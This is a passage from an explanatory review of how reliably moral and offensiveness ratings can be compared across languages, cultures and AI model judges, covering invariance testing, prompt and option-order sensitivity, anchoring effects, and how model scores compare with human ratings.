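Translation adds a further source of error, even when it is done with great care. Oshiro, McAuliffe and colleagues, in *Structural Validity Evidence for the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale Across 15 Languages*, analysed answers from 18,008 people to the English original and 14 translations. The Turkish version came from an earlier project. For each of the others, one group translated the English text, another independently translated the result back, and the two groups settled the discrepancies. Two fluent speakers from outside academia tried out the new version, and local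 laboratories suggested cultural adjustments.

Only the Hungarian and Spanish expert reviewers flagged any statements, and they objected to grammar. But just six translations (French, Italian, Russian, Slovak, Spanish and Turkish) had the same structure as the English version. All of these except the Russian also had the same loadings, but none had the same intercepts. The reviewers' comments predicted these results poorly, since the Spanish version did better than the Chinese one, which had no flagged statements.

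The largest discrepancies were in the Chinese and Russian versions, for the statements that people should feel obliged to donate a kidney and that it is wrong to keep money one doesn't need. Oshiro and colleagues estimated that such discrepancies shifted the Chinese version's total for the five statements about helping others by about five points, on a scale from 5 to 35. That is an average of about one point per statement, as large as the intercept gap in the example of the nurse.

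Some of the failures are less serious than others. The German version fitted the expected structure about as well as the English one (both had a CFI of 0.92), but still failed the test of equal structure. With 2,605 German-speaking participants, the test could detect quite small differences in structure. The scale also has weaknesses unrelated to translation. Its reliability was mostly between 0.5 and 0.7, and a CFI of 0.92 is below the 0.95 researchers usually want.

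### Justifiable acts and moral foundations

Sharing a language doesn't guarantee equal intercepts either. *Can We Compare Attitudes Towards Crime Around the World?* (2024) tested the Morally Debatable Behavior Scale using World Values Survey data from 59,482 people in 44 countries. The scale asks people how justifiable they find acts such as cheating on taxes, which is closer to a scalar ethical rating than asking whether they agree with statements about utilitarianism.

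The scale did not work the same way across all 44 countries, and the researchers then tested smaller groups. Six South-east Asian countries shared only the scale's structure, while four English-speaking countries also shared its loadings. In a separate analysis, intercepts were equal only across the North American and Australasian countries. Ranking all 44 countries by how justifiable their people find crime would therefore be unreliable.

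Two tests of another popular instrument, the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, led to conflicting conclusions. The questionnaire measures how much people's moral views depend on care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Much of the evidence for it came from volunteers on an English-language website. *Morality Beyond the WEIRD*, by Atari, Haidt and colleagues, discusses its record in societies that are less Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic (WEIRD). The paper cites Iurino and Saucier, who tested the 20-question short form in 27 countries with 8,055 people recruited through universities and colleges.

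Iurino and Saucier first tested the five-part model in nine countries. In all nine, it estimated a correlation above 1, which is impossible, between at least two of the five concerns. They regrouped the questions to fit the data and tried the new model in nine more countries. It ran properly in six, with 1,906 participants. In those six, the CFI was 0.870 with only the structure held equal, 0.819 with equal loadings and 0.621 with equal intercepts. Each added constraint lowered it by far more than 0.01. In the last nine countries, the model ran in only two. Iurino and Saucier suspected that it had too many factors, but thought that small samples, the short form and the fixed order of the questions might also have contributed.

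*The five-factor model of the moral foundations theory is stable* tested the same short form in 30 societies and concluded that the five-part structure holds in both WEIRD and other cultures, but found that the loadings differ between them. The two tests disagree about whether people everywhere have five distinct moral concerns. Neither supports comparing countries' average scores, because that requires equal loadings and intercepts.

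Atari and colleagues developed a successor, the MFQ-2, with data from 25 populations who answered in their local languages. It divides fairness into equality and proportionality (people should get what they have earned). They drafted and refined the questions with 3,360 people in five populations, then tested them with 3,902 people in 19. In a final study of 1,410 people in three populations, the new questionnaire predicted other measures better than the old one.

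Atari and colleagues conclude that the MFQ-2 is reliable and valid across cultures. It is probably a better basis for comparison than the original questionnaire, because its makers considered many cultures from the start. But the 19 samples averaged only about 205 people, roughly half the minimum of 400 that Oshiro and colleagues set for each language. Atari and colleagues also assessed comparability with the alignment method, which doesn't require every intercept to be equal.

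### Allowing some differences

A 12-question scale used in 44 countries has 528 intercepts, one for each question in each country. It would be surprising if every question had exactly the same intercept in all 44 countries, so statisticians have developed methods that allow for some differences.

Approximate invariance allows many small differences in intercepts between countries. For example, a researcher might assume that each question's intercepts vary between countries with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, so that about 95% are within 0.2 points of the average. If these deviations are independent across questions, they largely cancel out, and their average over 16 questions would have a standard deviation of only 0.025 points. They would not cancel out if people in one country agreed more readily with every question.

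The alignment method suits the opposite pattern, in which most questions work the same way everywhere but a few differ a lot. It selects the average attitudes that leave as few large differences in loadings and intercepts as possible, by minimizing the sum of roughly the square root of each remaining difference.

Suppose people in two countries rate five acts, and every loading is 1. The average ratings are equal for four of the acts, but people in country B rate burning a flag two points worse on average. The countries' overall averages then differ by 2 ÷ 5 = 0.4 points.

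| Assumed difference in attitude | Intercept differences that remain | Sum of square roots |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 2 | 1.4 |
| 0.4 | −0.4, −0.4, −0.4, −0.4, 1.6 | 3.8 |
| 2 | −2, −2, −2, −2, 0 | 5.7 |

Using this method, we would conclude that the countries have the same general attitude and that the flag question works differently in B. This conclusion is plausible, but it assumes that most of the questions are unbiased. If the flag question were the only unbiased one, the true difference would be 2 points and we would miss it.

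Oshiro and colleagues applied the method to English and the six translations that shared its structure. They used the rule of thumb that results are adequate if no more than 25% of items work differently. Counting each statement once per language, the method flagged 9 of 35 (26%) statements about helping others and 4 of 28 (14%) about harming some people to benefit more. Six of the 13 flagged statements were in Turkish. The method flagged nothing in French or Slovak, so comparisons between those two are much safer than comparisons with Turkish.

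### Are the tests too strict?

Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2023), in *Non-invariance?*, first published online in 2021, argue that a scale can fail these tests even if people everywhere understand the questions in the same way. Rating scales have a lowest and a highest score, which limits how much the answers can vary when the average is near either end:

largest possible variance = (average − lowest score) × (highest score − average)

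On a scale from 1 to 10, the standard deviation can be as high as 4.5 when the average is 5.5, but only about 2.1 when the average is 1.5. In a country where nearly everyone says that an act is never justifiable, the answers can hardly vary with the underlying attitude, so the question's estimated loading may be low. The same question can have a much higher loading in a country where people are divided.

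Welzel and colleagues also argue that failing the tests of invariance does little practical harm. They use an index of emancipative values, which measures support for freedom of choice and equality of opportunity. The index fails the tests, but they find that it still relates to other variables as theory predicts.

In *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues (2023) dispute both arguments. They point out that factor models designed for ordered categories can handle answers bunched near the end of a scale. They also object that correlations with other variables can't establish that scores are comparable, because interpreting those correlations already assumes they are. They give two examples in which ignoring a lack of invariance substantially distorts the conclusions.

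Researchers also disagree about what an index is. Welzel and colleagues treat emancipative values as the sum of their parts, much as a price index sums the prices of different goods. On this view, the parts need not rise and fall together, just as bread and petrol prices need not. The usual tests assume instead that an underlying attitude causes the answers. Meuleman and colleagues say that Welzel and colleagues haven't given enough theoretical reason to prefer treating the values as a sum.

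Bias can produce the correlations that a theory predicts. Suppose two questionnaires measure unrelated attitudes, but people in some countries tend to agree with every statement. Those countries will score higher on both, and the national averages will be correlated. The supplement to *The Index of Emancipative Values* simulates this kind of effect. *Evidence of Validity Does not Rule out Systematic Bias* acknowledges that applying the standard tests to unsuitable data can mislead, but presents simulations and survey data in which bias also affects the expected relationships.

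Welzel, Kruse and Brunkert (2023) reply in *Against the Mainstream* with a mathematical proof that differences between national averages on a closed scale produce a lack of invariance. Their argument is a good reason not to treat a failed invariance test as proof that people understood the questions differently, but it doesn't make the averages safe to compare. An index could still correlate strongly with national wealth even if several countries' scores were a point too high.

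How much this matters depends on how the ratings are used. *The mismeasure of culture* argues that strict standards arose from concern about fairness in selecting individuals, where a biased test could keep someone out of a job or university, and that comparisons between societies rarely need them. Some uses of AI are closer to selection, such as a moderation system that removes every comment scoring above a fixed threshold. An error in the level of the scores then changes which comments the system removes.

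### Pooled ratings in AI training data

The best evidence on ratings collected for AI systems concerns offensive language, not morality. In *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues had 4,309 people from 21 countries rate online comments on a five-point scale starting at 0. Each person rated 40 comments, and each comment in the main set had at least three raters from each of eight world regions. The comments were all in English, and all the raters said they read it well. This avoided translation but probably made the raters less typical of their countries.

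The average rating was 1.19 in the Arab countries and 1.13 in Latin America, but 0.80 in Oceania and in the region made up of China, Japan, South Korea and Vietnam. Regional differences remained after Davani and colleagues accounted for age, gender or economic status. Half of the raters received a definition of "extremely offensive", and regional differences were somewhat smaller in this group. However, the definition covered only the top of the scale and left the other points open to interpretation.

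These averages alone can't show whether people in Latin America are more easily offended than people in Oceania or just choose higher numbers for the same feeling. Data on the raters' own values can't show this either. Within countries, people who scored a point higher on care in the MFQ-2, a questionnaire about moral values, rated comments 0.14 points more offensive. Caring more about harm may make people more sensitive to insults, but people who tend to choose high numbers would also score higher on both scales.

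Differences between individuals accounted for 39.5% of the variance in the ratings, compared with 2.9% for countries and 0.7% for regions. A rater's nationality therefore poorly predicts how they will rate a comment. National differences still affect average ratings, because averaging over many raters from one country doesn't remove them. If a company moved its annotation work from Oceania to Latin America, the average rating of comments like these would rise from 0.80 to 1.13, and a filter with a fixed threshold would probably block more of them.

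The company could subtract each country's average before pooling the ratings. This would remove differences in how people use the scale, but also any real difference in how offensive they find the comments. To tell the two apart, the company would need enough people in each country to rate the same comments, and some independent reason to think that certain comments are equally offensive everywhere.

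Davani and colleagues also compared their raters with Perspective API, a commercial tool that scores comments for toxicity. Its scores correlated most closely with majority ratings from Latin America and the Arab countries, and least with those from Oceania and the region that includes China. The tool may reflect some cultures' views more than others'. But Welzel and colleagues' argument about closed scales applies here too. Where raters give most comments a 0, their ratings vary less, which can lower the correlation with any tool's scores.

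Language models can also misstate a culture's moral views when developers use them in place of local raters. Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI Systems Accurately Estimate Moral Diversity Around the Globe?*, compared models' estimates of moral views in 48 countries with survey answers from 90,802 people. The models were less accurate about non-Western societies, especially those in the Middle East, than about Western ones.

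*Scientists tested AI’s moral compass* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in which researchers asked models including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o to predict how the average person in each country would answer a moral questionnaire on a scale from 1 to 5. The models overestimated moral concern in countries such as the United States, Canada and Australia, and underestimated it in countries such as Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia. The researchers also surveyed 4,666 people in nine countries in local languages and prompted the models in the same languages, but the models' estimates were still too low for non-Western populations. These GPT models are several generations old, so current models' errors may differ in size.

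The models clearly predicted the survey answers wrongly, but they may not have been equally wrong about people's values. The researchers adjusted the survey data for age and sex, but this doesn't remove a national habit of agreeing with statements. If Nigerians agree more readily than Americans, a model that understood Nigerian values but not this habit would also underestimate their scores. *Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models*, an earlier version of the research, reports that the models tended to overestimate care and underestimate purity. A general habit of agreeing can't easily explain why the errors differed between values, so this pattern is stronger evidence that the models misjudged the values themselves.

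## Does a model judge give the same case the same score?

A model judge can rate the nurse's snooping a hundred times, and each attempt starts afresh unless the prompt includes the earlier answers, whereas people asked twice may remember what they said. A researcher can repeat the same prompt or change something that shouldn't matter, such as the order of the answer options. A judge can give nearly identical scores when the prompt stays the same but very different ones when a trivial detail changes.

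### Why repeats can look perfect

A setting called temperature controls how a language model chooses among its possible answers. At temperature 1, the model picks each answer with the probability it has assigned to that answer. At lower temperatures it picks the most likely answer more often, and at temperature 0 it in principle picks that answer every time.

Suppose a judge rating the nurse gives −3 a probability of 55% and −2 a probability of 45%. At temperature 0, it will answer −3 every time. If a small change of wording reverses the two probabilities, it will answer −2 every time, even though its expected score has moved by only 0.1, from −2.55 to −2.45. At temperature 1, two answers would agree 50.5% of the time if the wording were the same and 49.5% of the time if it differed. Temperature 0 therefore hides how close the decision was and makes the effect of the rewording look much larger.

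A test of rewording has to account for how often a judge disagrees with itself when the wording stays the same. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) gave 25 model judges 880 items in two wordings, using each wording twice, and subtracted the agreement between repeats from the agreement between wordings. The tasks concerned facts and general answer quality, not morals. Rewording reduced agreement on all four tasks. The largest loss, about three times the next largest, came when judges rated the coherence of a summary from 1 to 5. Coherence still had the largest loss when the researchers reduced its scale to two categories, so the number of points on the scale doesn't fully explain the result.

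The subtraction can also make an inconsistent judge look better than it is, because its agreement is already low and can't fall much further. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore don't interpret results for judges that agree with themselves less than 90% of the time.

A judge's total score can stay almost the same while many individual results change. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) reran a judge on a benchmark of general answer quality, with the same prompts and answers. The total moved by about one point, but the outcome changed for 21.2% of the prompts. Asking the judge only for a label changed the outcome for a further 28.2% of prompts and lowered the total by about four points. This much variation may be tolerable for ranking whole models, but not for deciding whether a particular answer was acceptable.

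Choosing the best wording doesn't solve the problem either. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared five wordings of the same judging prompts, again for general grading, and no wording consistently matched people best. When the researchers resampled their data, the default wording matched people best in only 5–24% of samples, about as often as a wording picked at random would.

### The same dilemma, told differently

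The most detailed test on moral content is in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026), which used 2,939 everyday dilemmas from the Reddit forum where strangers vote on who was in the wrong. Four models (GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5 72B) judged whether the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one was at fault, or asked for more information. The models gave verdicts rather than ratings on a scale, so the study can't detect a change from "slightly wrong" to "very wrong".

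Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then made 11 altered versions of each dilemma:

- Three had surface edits, such as a removed sentence or an added remark about the weather.
- Two changed the point of view. One told the story in the third person, and the other kept the first person but removed the forum's slang.
- Six added persuasive cues, such as "Most people I talked to say I overreacted" or "I don't think I did anything wrong here."

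Two people checked 100 of the altered dilemmas and agreed that all kept the original conflict. The researchers counted a change whenever a model's verdict on an altered dilemma differed from its most common verdict in three runs of the original.

| Model | Three identical runs didn't all agree | Changed after surface edits | Changed with point of view | Changed after persuasive cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
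| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 7.3% | 17.2% | 12.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2% | 7.1% | 22.8% | 10.7% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% | 8.2% | 27.0% | 10.6% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 9.8% | 7.6% | 30.2% | 10.0% |
| All four | 8.3% | 7.5% | 24.3% | 10.8% |

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that surface edits mostly had no more effect than random variation, because 7.5% of verdicts differed after an edit, while three runs of the original disagreed for 8.3% of dilemmas. But three runs have more chances to disagree than the single verdict given to each altered dilemma. If two verdicts are plausible for a dilemma, one extra run of the original would differ from the majority between a third and two thirds as often as three runs fail to agree. The baseline is therefore roughly 3–6%, so the surface edits probably did change some verdicts.

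The effect of point of view is too large for this correction to matter, but its cause is less certain because the judging prompt changed along with the story. The model chose from the forum's own verdicts, such as "You're the Asshole", for the original posts, but judged whether the author was "in the wrong" for the first-person rewrites. Some of the 24.3% may come from the new labels. Rewriting could also alter a dilemma slightly, for example by making the narrator seem more distant from the people involved.

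Changing a verdict in response to a persuasive cue can be reasonable. For example, a careful judge might blame a narrator more if they admit that they have reacted this way before. The change is harder to defend in the case of a man who asked whether he was wrong to question his girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea, which made her anxious. Three of the four models at first said that no one was at fault, but all three blamed him when the researchers replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here". Across all the dilemmas, such self-justification made models blame narrators slightly more often.

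In 58% of the changes, the model switched between blaming the narrator and clearing them. Verdicts changed least often when the original verdict blamed only the other party, and most often when it blamed everyone or no one. Models also changed their verdicts more on dilemmas where their repeated answers had already varied. The models probably had no clear preference in these cases, like people who reversed their close kidney choices.

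### Changing only the instructions

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also changed how they asked for the verdict in 100 dilemmas whose text they left unaltered. When the models had to explain themselves before giving a verdict instead of afterwards, 22.8% of verdicts changed. Moving the instructions into the system prompt, a separate message that sets up the model's task, changed 22.5%. That move changed 39% of GPT-4.1's verdicts, even though the model had given three identical verdicts on 96.1% of the full set of dilemmas.

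The researchers conclude that how the question is asked matters more than anything else they tested. The comparison isn't quite fair, because they chose the 100 dilemmas so that GPT-4.1's four main verdicts were equally common. In the full set, more than half of the verdicts blamed only the other party, and those verdicts are the most stable. The smaller set therefore has a larger share of unstable cases than the full set.

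When the models saw only the dilemma, with no instructions, 55% of the verdicts changed. The models replied with ordinary advice in this condition, so another model had to sort each reply into a verdict. Two people who sorted 59 of these replies agreed on 67.8% of them, a kappa of 0.588. The sorting model agreed with them less (kappas of 0.356 and 0.465), so sorting errors must account for some of the 55%.

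The human kappa of 0.588 measures how consistently two people interpreted the models' replies, not how consistently people judge the dilemmas. Because the study didn't ask people to judge the altered versions, we can't tell from it whether models are more easily swayed than people. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong found that 14% of ratings crossed the midpoint after a week, but this is only a rough comparison because they used life-and-death dilemmas and kept the wording the same.

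All four models are several generations old, and newer ones may be more consistent. Longer reasoning didn't clearly help at the time. Four models that reasoned at length before answering still changed 19.4% of their verdicts when asked in a different way.

Researchers also have to decide which changes a judge should ignore. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) tests judges with typing errors, extra line breaks and synonyms, but treats a restructured prompt as a new measuring instrument that needs its own reliability test. On this view, asking for the explanation before the score creates a second judge, and there is no reason to assume the two judges' scores are interchangeable.

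### The order of the options

A model that always picks the first option will give perfectly repeatable ratings, but they reveal nothing about its values. It will answer "strongly disagree" every time if that option comes first, and "strongly agree" every time if the researcher reverses the list.

*Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) found a similar problem in an earlier study of driverless-car dilemmas, where models had to choose which group of people would survive. Changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" often reversed the apparent preferences of an older model, Llama 2 7B. The earlier study had also distributed some features unevenly between the two cases. If young people appear more often in Case 1, for example, a model that favours Case 1 will seem to value the young.

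Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, tested whether the order of the answer options changes how 17 models answer the original Moral Foundations Questionnaire. On this questionnaire, the models rate how much they agree with general moral statements, or how relevant a consideration is to right and wrong, instead of scoring particular acts. The researchers asked each question separately. When they reversed the order of the options, between 40% and 72% of answers stayed exactly the same, depending on the model.

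| Model | Same answer after "Your answer:" became "Your answer?" | Same answer after rewording the question | Same answer after reversing the options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 88% | 64% | 40% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 92% | 63% | 72% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 97% | 56% | 47% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67% | 62% | 62% |

The punctuation test roughly shows how much each model's answers vary when nothing relevant has changed. For Qwen 2.5 72B, a question mark changed almost no answers, while reversing the order of the options changed more than half. Gemini 2.5 Pro changed a third of its answers after the question mark alone, so most of its apparent sensitivity to order may be random variation. The measure also counts every change equally as a failure, whether the answer moves from "slightly agree" to "moderately agree" or from one end of the scale to the other.

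Rewording is a less clear-cut test because new words can subtly change the question. Jung and colleagues therefore gave both the original and reworded questionnaires to 144 people in the United States. Most models were about as consistent as these people, but the people answered both versions in one session and may have remembered their first answers. The researchers did not test people with the options reversed, relying on earlier research that found reversing them has little effect.

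The questionnaire also failed to predict the advice the models gave. Jung and colleagues asked the models for advice on dilemmas, such as whether to report an underperforming colleague. For each of the five moral concerns, they compared a model's questionnaire score with how often its advice favoured that concern. Across the 16 models in this comparison, the correlations were weak or negative. They are imprecise with so few models, but they give no support for using the questionnaire to predict a model's moral advice.

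### Showing the judge an earlier score

Developers often ask a model to revise an answer until a judge accepts it. The judge's prompt may then include the score from the previous round. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) tested whether including the earlier score changes the new one. They used general grading tasks, such as scoring summaries, code reviews and stories, but no moral ratings.

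Eight models scored the same 20 texts in three conditions, using a scale from 0 to 5 with 4 as the pass mark. In the first condition, the judge saw only the task, the text and the scoring guide. In the second, the prompt also described the text as a revision. The third added an attempt number and an earlier score below 4, which the researchers had chosen at random.

With all this added information, the average score fell by 0.71 points for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 0.41 for GPT-4.1, but by only 0.01 for Llama 3.1 8B. The 95% confidence interval for this change excluded zero for seven of the eight models. The share of texts that passed fell by 22 percentage points with Claude as the judge and by 14 with GPT-4.1.

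A closer test of GPT-4.1 on one creative-writing task separates the effect of calling the text a revision from the effect of the other information:

| What the prompt added | Average score | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.00 | – |
| The text is a revision | 4.80 | −0.20 |
| The text is a revision, with an attempt number and a low earlier score | 4.36 | −0.44 |

About a third of the total drop therefore came from the revision framing alone. The other two thirds can't be attributed with certainty to the earlier score, because the attempt number appeared at the same time. Kapetanovic and colleagues note that they would need a similar prompt with an irrelevant number to separate the two effects.

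In classic anchoring experiments, people give lower estimates when they start from a lower number. On the creative-writing task, GPT-4.1 gave almost the same score whether the earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9. It seemed to respond to the presence of a failing score, regardless of how low that score was. On a summary task, however, each extra point in the earlier score raised the new one by about 0.27 points. A warning to ignore the earlier score removed this relationship, but scores still dropped overall.

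Lowering the score in this situation may be reasonable. The prompt presented the earlier score as genuine, and a human marker who heard that a colleague had failed an essay might sensibly look harder for faults. But the new score is no longer independent of the first. If a researcher averages the two scores, or treats their similarity as evidence of reliability, the first judge's mistake counts twice.

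### From 0 to 5, or from 0 to 100?

People's ratings depend on the scale and the surrounding cases, and the range of the scale also affects model judges' ratings. Li and colleagues had twelve students and six models score the same items from 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. All of them could use fractions, so 3.5 out of 5 had an exact equivalent on the other scales. If they had just converted their scores from one scale to another, agreement would have been the same on all three.

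| Absolute agreement (ICC) between the average student and average model scores | 0–5 | 0–10 | 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six benchmarks | 0.853 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
| MoralChoice, the moral benchmark | 0.891 | 0.843 | 0.857 |

Agreement was highest on the 0-to-5 scale, both overall and on the moral scenarios. Li and colleagues sensibly recommend treating the scale as part of a judge's design, but their results are weaker evidence for the 0-to-5 scale in particular. Only 25 of the items were moral scenarios, and with so few cases a coefficient of this size has a standard error of roughly 0.05. Agreement was also highest on different scales for other benchmarks, such as the 0-to-10 scale for MT-Bench, which measures general answer quality.

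Li and colleagues also compared each model's scores across the three scales, after converting them to the same range. On MoralChoice, the absolute-agreement ICC averaged 0.958 over the six models, compared with 0.740 on MT-Bench. The models ran at temperature 1, so their scores would have varied somewhat even on a single scale. For moral scenarios like these, the choice of scale seems to matter less than how the researcher tells the story or orders the options, though no single study compares all three.

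### Consistent scores, large errors

In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had two small models score 300 answers from 0 to 100, three times each. The answers came from a small version of GPT-2, a much older model. The scores were for general quality, not morals. Nine people scored the same answers.

| Judge | Same score all three times | Correlation with people's average | Average difference from people |
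|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 97.3% | 0.275 | 23.0 points too high |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 92.3% | 0.340 | 9.5 points too high |

The people's scores had an average correlation of 0.967 with one another, so noise in the human ratings can't explain the judges' low correlations. Most of the judges' error was systematic. We can split each score into four parts:

judge's score = people's average + constant bias + error specific to this answer + random error

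Repeating the prompt reveals only the random error, which was tiny. Llama was also too lenient overall, as the last column shows. A researcher could correct this constant bias by subtracting 23 points from every Llama score, but the correlation would still be 0.275. The correlation is low mainly because Llama gave some answers too much credit and others too little, and made the same errors each time.

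Calling all of the difference between a model judge's ethical ratings and people's average "error" assumes that the average is the right target. When people disagree about an act, the judge may differ from their average because its scores consistently match one side's. Repeating the prompt can't show whether that is a mistake or a defensible moral view.

In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) studied 12 model judges of school essays. One or two scores from the same judge were enough for a reliability of 0.80 across repeats. More repeats made the scores steadier but no more accurate, because repetition did not remove the bias in them.

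## Do model judges' scores match human ratings?

Researchers usually check a model judge against people by correlating its scores with average human ratings, even though a judge can be too lenient or too extreme and still have a high correlation.

### A correlation of 0.95

The best-known comparison of model and human ethical ratings is in *Can AI language models replace human participants* (2023), by Danica Dillion, Kurt Gray and two other researchers. They compared GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 scenarios from five published papers with the average human ratings, and found a correlation of 0.95. The scenarios included mild wrongs such as yelling at a server. According to Axios' *Social scientists look to AI models to study human behavior* (2023), the researchers had first given the model 16 other scenarios.

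Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes a later study, led by the university's Matthew Grizzard, in which 940 people rated 60 moral, immoral and neutral situations. The researchers compared the average ratings with predictions from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. The correlations were again high, but the models' ratings differed clearly from people's in 52 of the 60 situations. The models tended to rate good and neutral acts as better than people did, and bad acts as worse. Judge A in the opening example made the same kind of error by doubling every human average.

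The models also gave few different scores. Across the 60 situations, one used nine and the other used 16, while the average human ratings had 57 different values. This comparison is a little unfair to the models, because an average can fall between points on the scale and a single rater's answers usually can't. A single person might not have used many more than nine values either. But the models gave identical scores to situations that people, on average, rated very differently.

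The count of 52 is hard to interpret without the size of the gaps, because even a small gap is statistically detectable with enough raters. Another study of the same kind of scenarios reports gap sizes.

### Changing a few words

*Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* took 30 of the scenarios from the 2023 comparison and changed a few words in each, sometimes only a single letter, so that the meaning changed much more than the wording. Each of 374 people in the United States then rated either the original or the altered scenarios from −4 to +4. Four models rated both sets: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 70B and Centaur, a version of that Llama model trained on about 10 million human answers from psychology experiments.

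On the original scenarios, the models' ratings had correlations of 0.97 to 0.99 with people's. Ratings can correlate this strongly and still differ in value. GPT-4o-mini had a correlation of 0.99, but in the published averages its ratings differed from people's by a mean of about 0.9 points and were further from zero in 29 of the 30 scenarios.

The choice of scenarios made a high correlation easy to achieve. People gave 16 of the acts an average of at least 2.4 and the other 14 an average below −1.9. A judge that gave every good act +3 and every bad act −3 would also have had a correlation of 0.99. GPT-4o-mini's correlation with people's ratings was only about 0.6 within the 14 bad acts and close to zero within the 16 good ones. These figures are imprecise because there are so few acts, but they suggest that the model was much better at separating good acts from bad ones than at ranking the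 acts within each group.

The altered scenarios were much harder for the models:

| Original → altered scenario | People's average | GPT-4o-mini's average |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame him → to shave him | −2.9 → 0.5 | −3.9 → −3.8 |
| Setting traps to kill stray cats → rats | −2.8 → 1.2 | −4.0 → −1.6 |
| Campaigning to release wrongfully → rightfully convicted prisoners | 2.6 → −1.4 | 3.9 → 3.8 |
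| Rescuing an injured kitten from a tree → a tree from an injured kitten | 3.1 → 0.8 | 3.8 → 3.6 |

The correlations with people's ratings fell to between 0.46 and 0.64. The alterations moved people's average ratings by 2.20 points per scenario, but moved GPT-4o-mini's by only 0.42. Centaur was the most responsive model, and its ratings moved by 1.25. The paper concludes that the models generalise from similar wording rather than similar meaning. This fits GPT-4o-mini's answers about the prisoners well, but fits the traps less well, because replacing the cats with rats moved the model's rating by more than two points in the same direction as people's.

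### A reply with 144 scenarios

Some of the researchers behind the 2023 result replied with a larger test in *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments* (Dillion, Liu and colleagues, 2026). They chose 72 of the original scenarios and wrote a new version of each, changing who was helped or harmed, how vulnerable the victim was, or whether the act was intentional. They recruited 727 people, representative of the United States in age, gender and ethnicity, to rate the scenarios from −4 to +4.

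Correlations between the models' ratings and people's averages ranged from 0.93 for GPT-3.5 to 0.97 for GPT-5. The researchers also calculated each model's mean squared error, which is the average squared gap between its ratings and the human averages. The square root of this number is a typical error in points, with large errors counting more heavily.

| Model | Mean squared error | Square root, in points |
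|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.57 | 0.75 |
| GPT-5 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.37 | 1.17 |
| GPT-3.5 | 1.92 | 1.39 |

GPT-5's scores correlated most strongly with human ratings, but those of Qwen3-32B, a much smaller model, were closer to the ratings people actually gave. A developer who needs a fixed pass mark might therefore prefer Qwen3-32B, while one who only wants to rank cases might prefer GPT-5.

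To measure the uncertainty in human averages, Dillion and colleagues repeatedly split the human ratings into two random halves, whose averages differed by a mean of 0.23 points per scenario. They argue that a statistically significant gap between a model and people doesn't by itself show a meaningful disagreement, since even two groups of people differ significantly. This is a good objection to relying on a bare count of significant differences, such as 52 out of 60.

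However, the models' errors are much larger than the gap between the halves. If the errors roughly follow a bell curve, the typical errors in the table correspond to average gaps of about 0.6 to 1.1 points, three to five times the gap between the halves. Even this comparison favors the models, because each half contains only half of the ratings and so has a noisier average than the full sample. Sampling noise would put the full sample's average only about 0.12 points from the population average.

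Three of the four models showed no significant tendency to rate acts too high or too low overall. But this test can't detect the pattern Grizzard found. If a model rates good acts a point too high and bad acts a point too low, its errors average to zero.

### Were the altered scenarios fair?

Dillion and colleagues also argue that some of the altered scenarios in the earlier study were too strange to be a good test. In one, people rated someone who closed an elevator door "before an elderly mosquito could get in". When people rated how confusing each scenario was, the earlier study's altered scenarios averaged 2.70, compared with 1.58 for Dillion and colleagues' new scenarios and about 1.45 for the originals. People also disagreed more about how moral the confusing ones were.

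Across the four models, the average error was 1.08 points larger on the earlier study's altered scenarios than on its originals. Adjusting for confusion reduced this difference to 0.63 points. Adjusting for disagreement between people as well reduced it to 0.44, which was no longer statistically significant. But with only 30 pairs of scenarios, the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.21 to 1.08, so confusion and disagreement could explain all of the difference or none of it. Dillion and colleagues acknowledge that people may disagree because a scenario is morally contested, and that adjusting for such disagreement could hide a real weakness of the models.

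The models did almost as well on the new scenarios as on the originals, with correlations of 0.89 to 0.95 compared with 0.97 to 0.98. The average error was 0.08 points larger, which was not a significant difference. The 2023 result therefore probably didn't depend mainly on the models having seen the original scenarios and ratings in their training data. This doesn't fully address the findings of the other study, which deliberately kept the wording nearly the same. People are unlikely to be confused about whether rightfully convicted prisoners should stay in prison, but GPT-4o-mini rated the campaign to release them at 3.8.

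### Reproducing human disagreement

A model judge's score can match the average human rating without showing how much people disagree. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* describes a scenario in which handing one employee over to smugglers would save the others. People rated this option from 1 ("not at all moral") to 7 ("very moral"), and 29.7% chose 1 while 33% chose 5, 6 or 7. ChatGPT gave it a 2 every time, and Claude Sonnet a 3.

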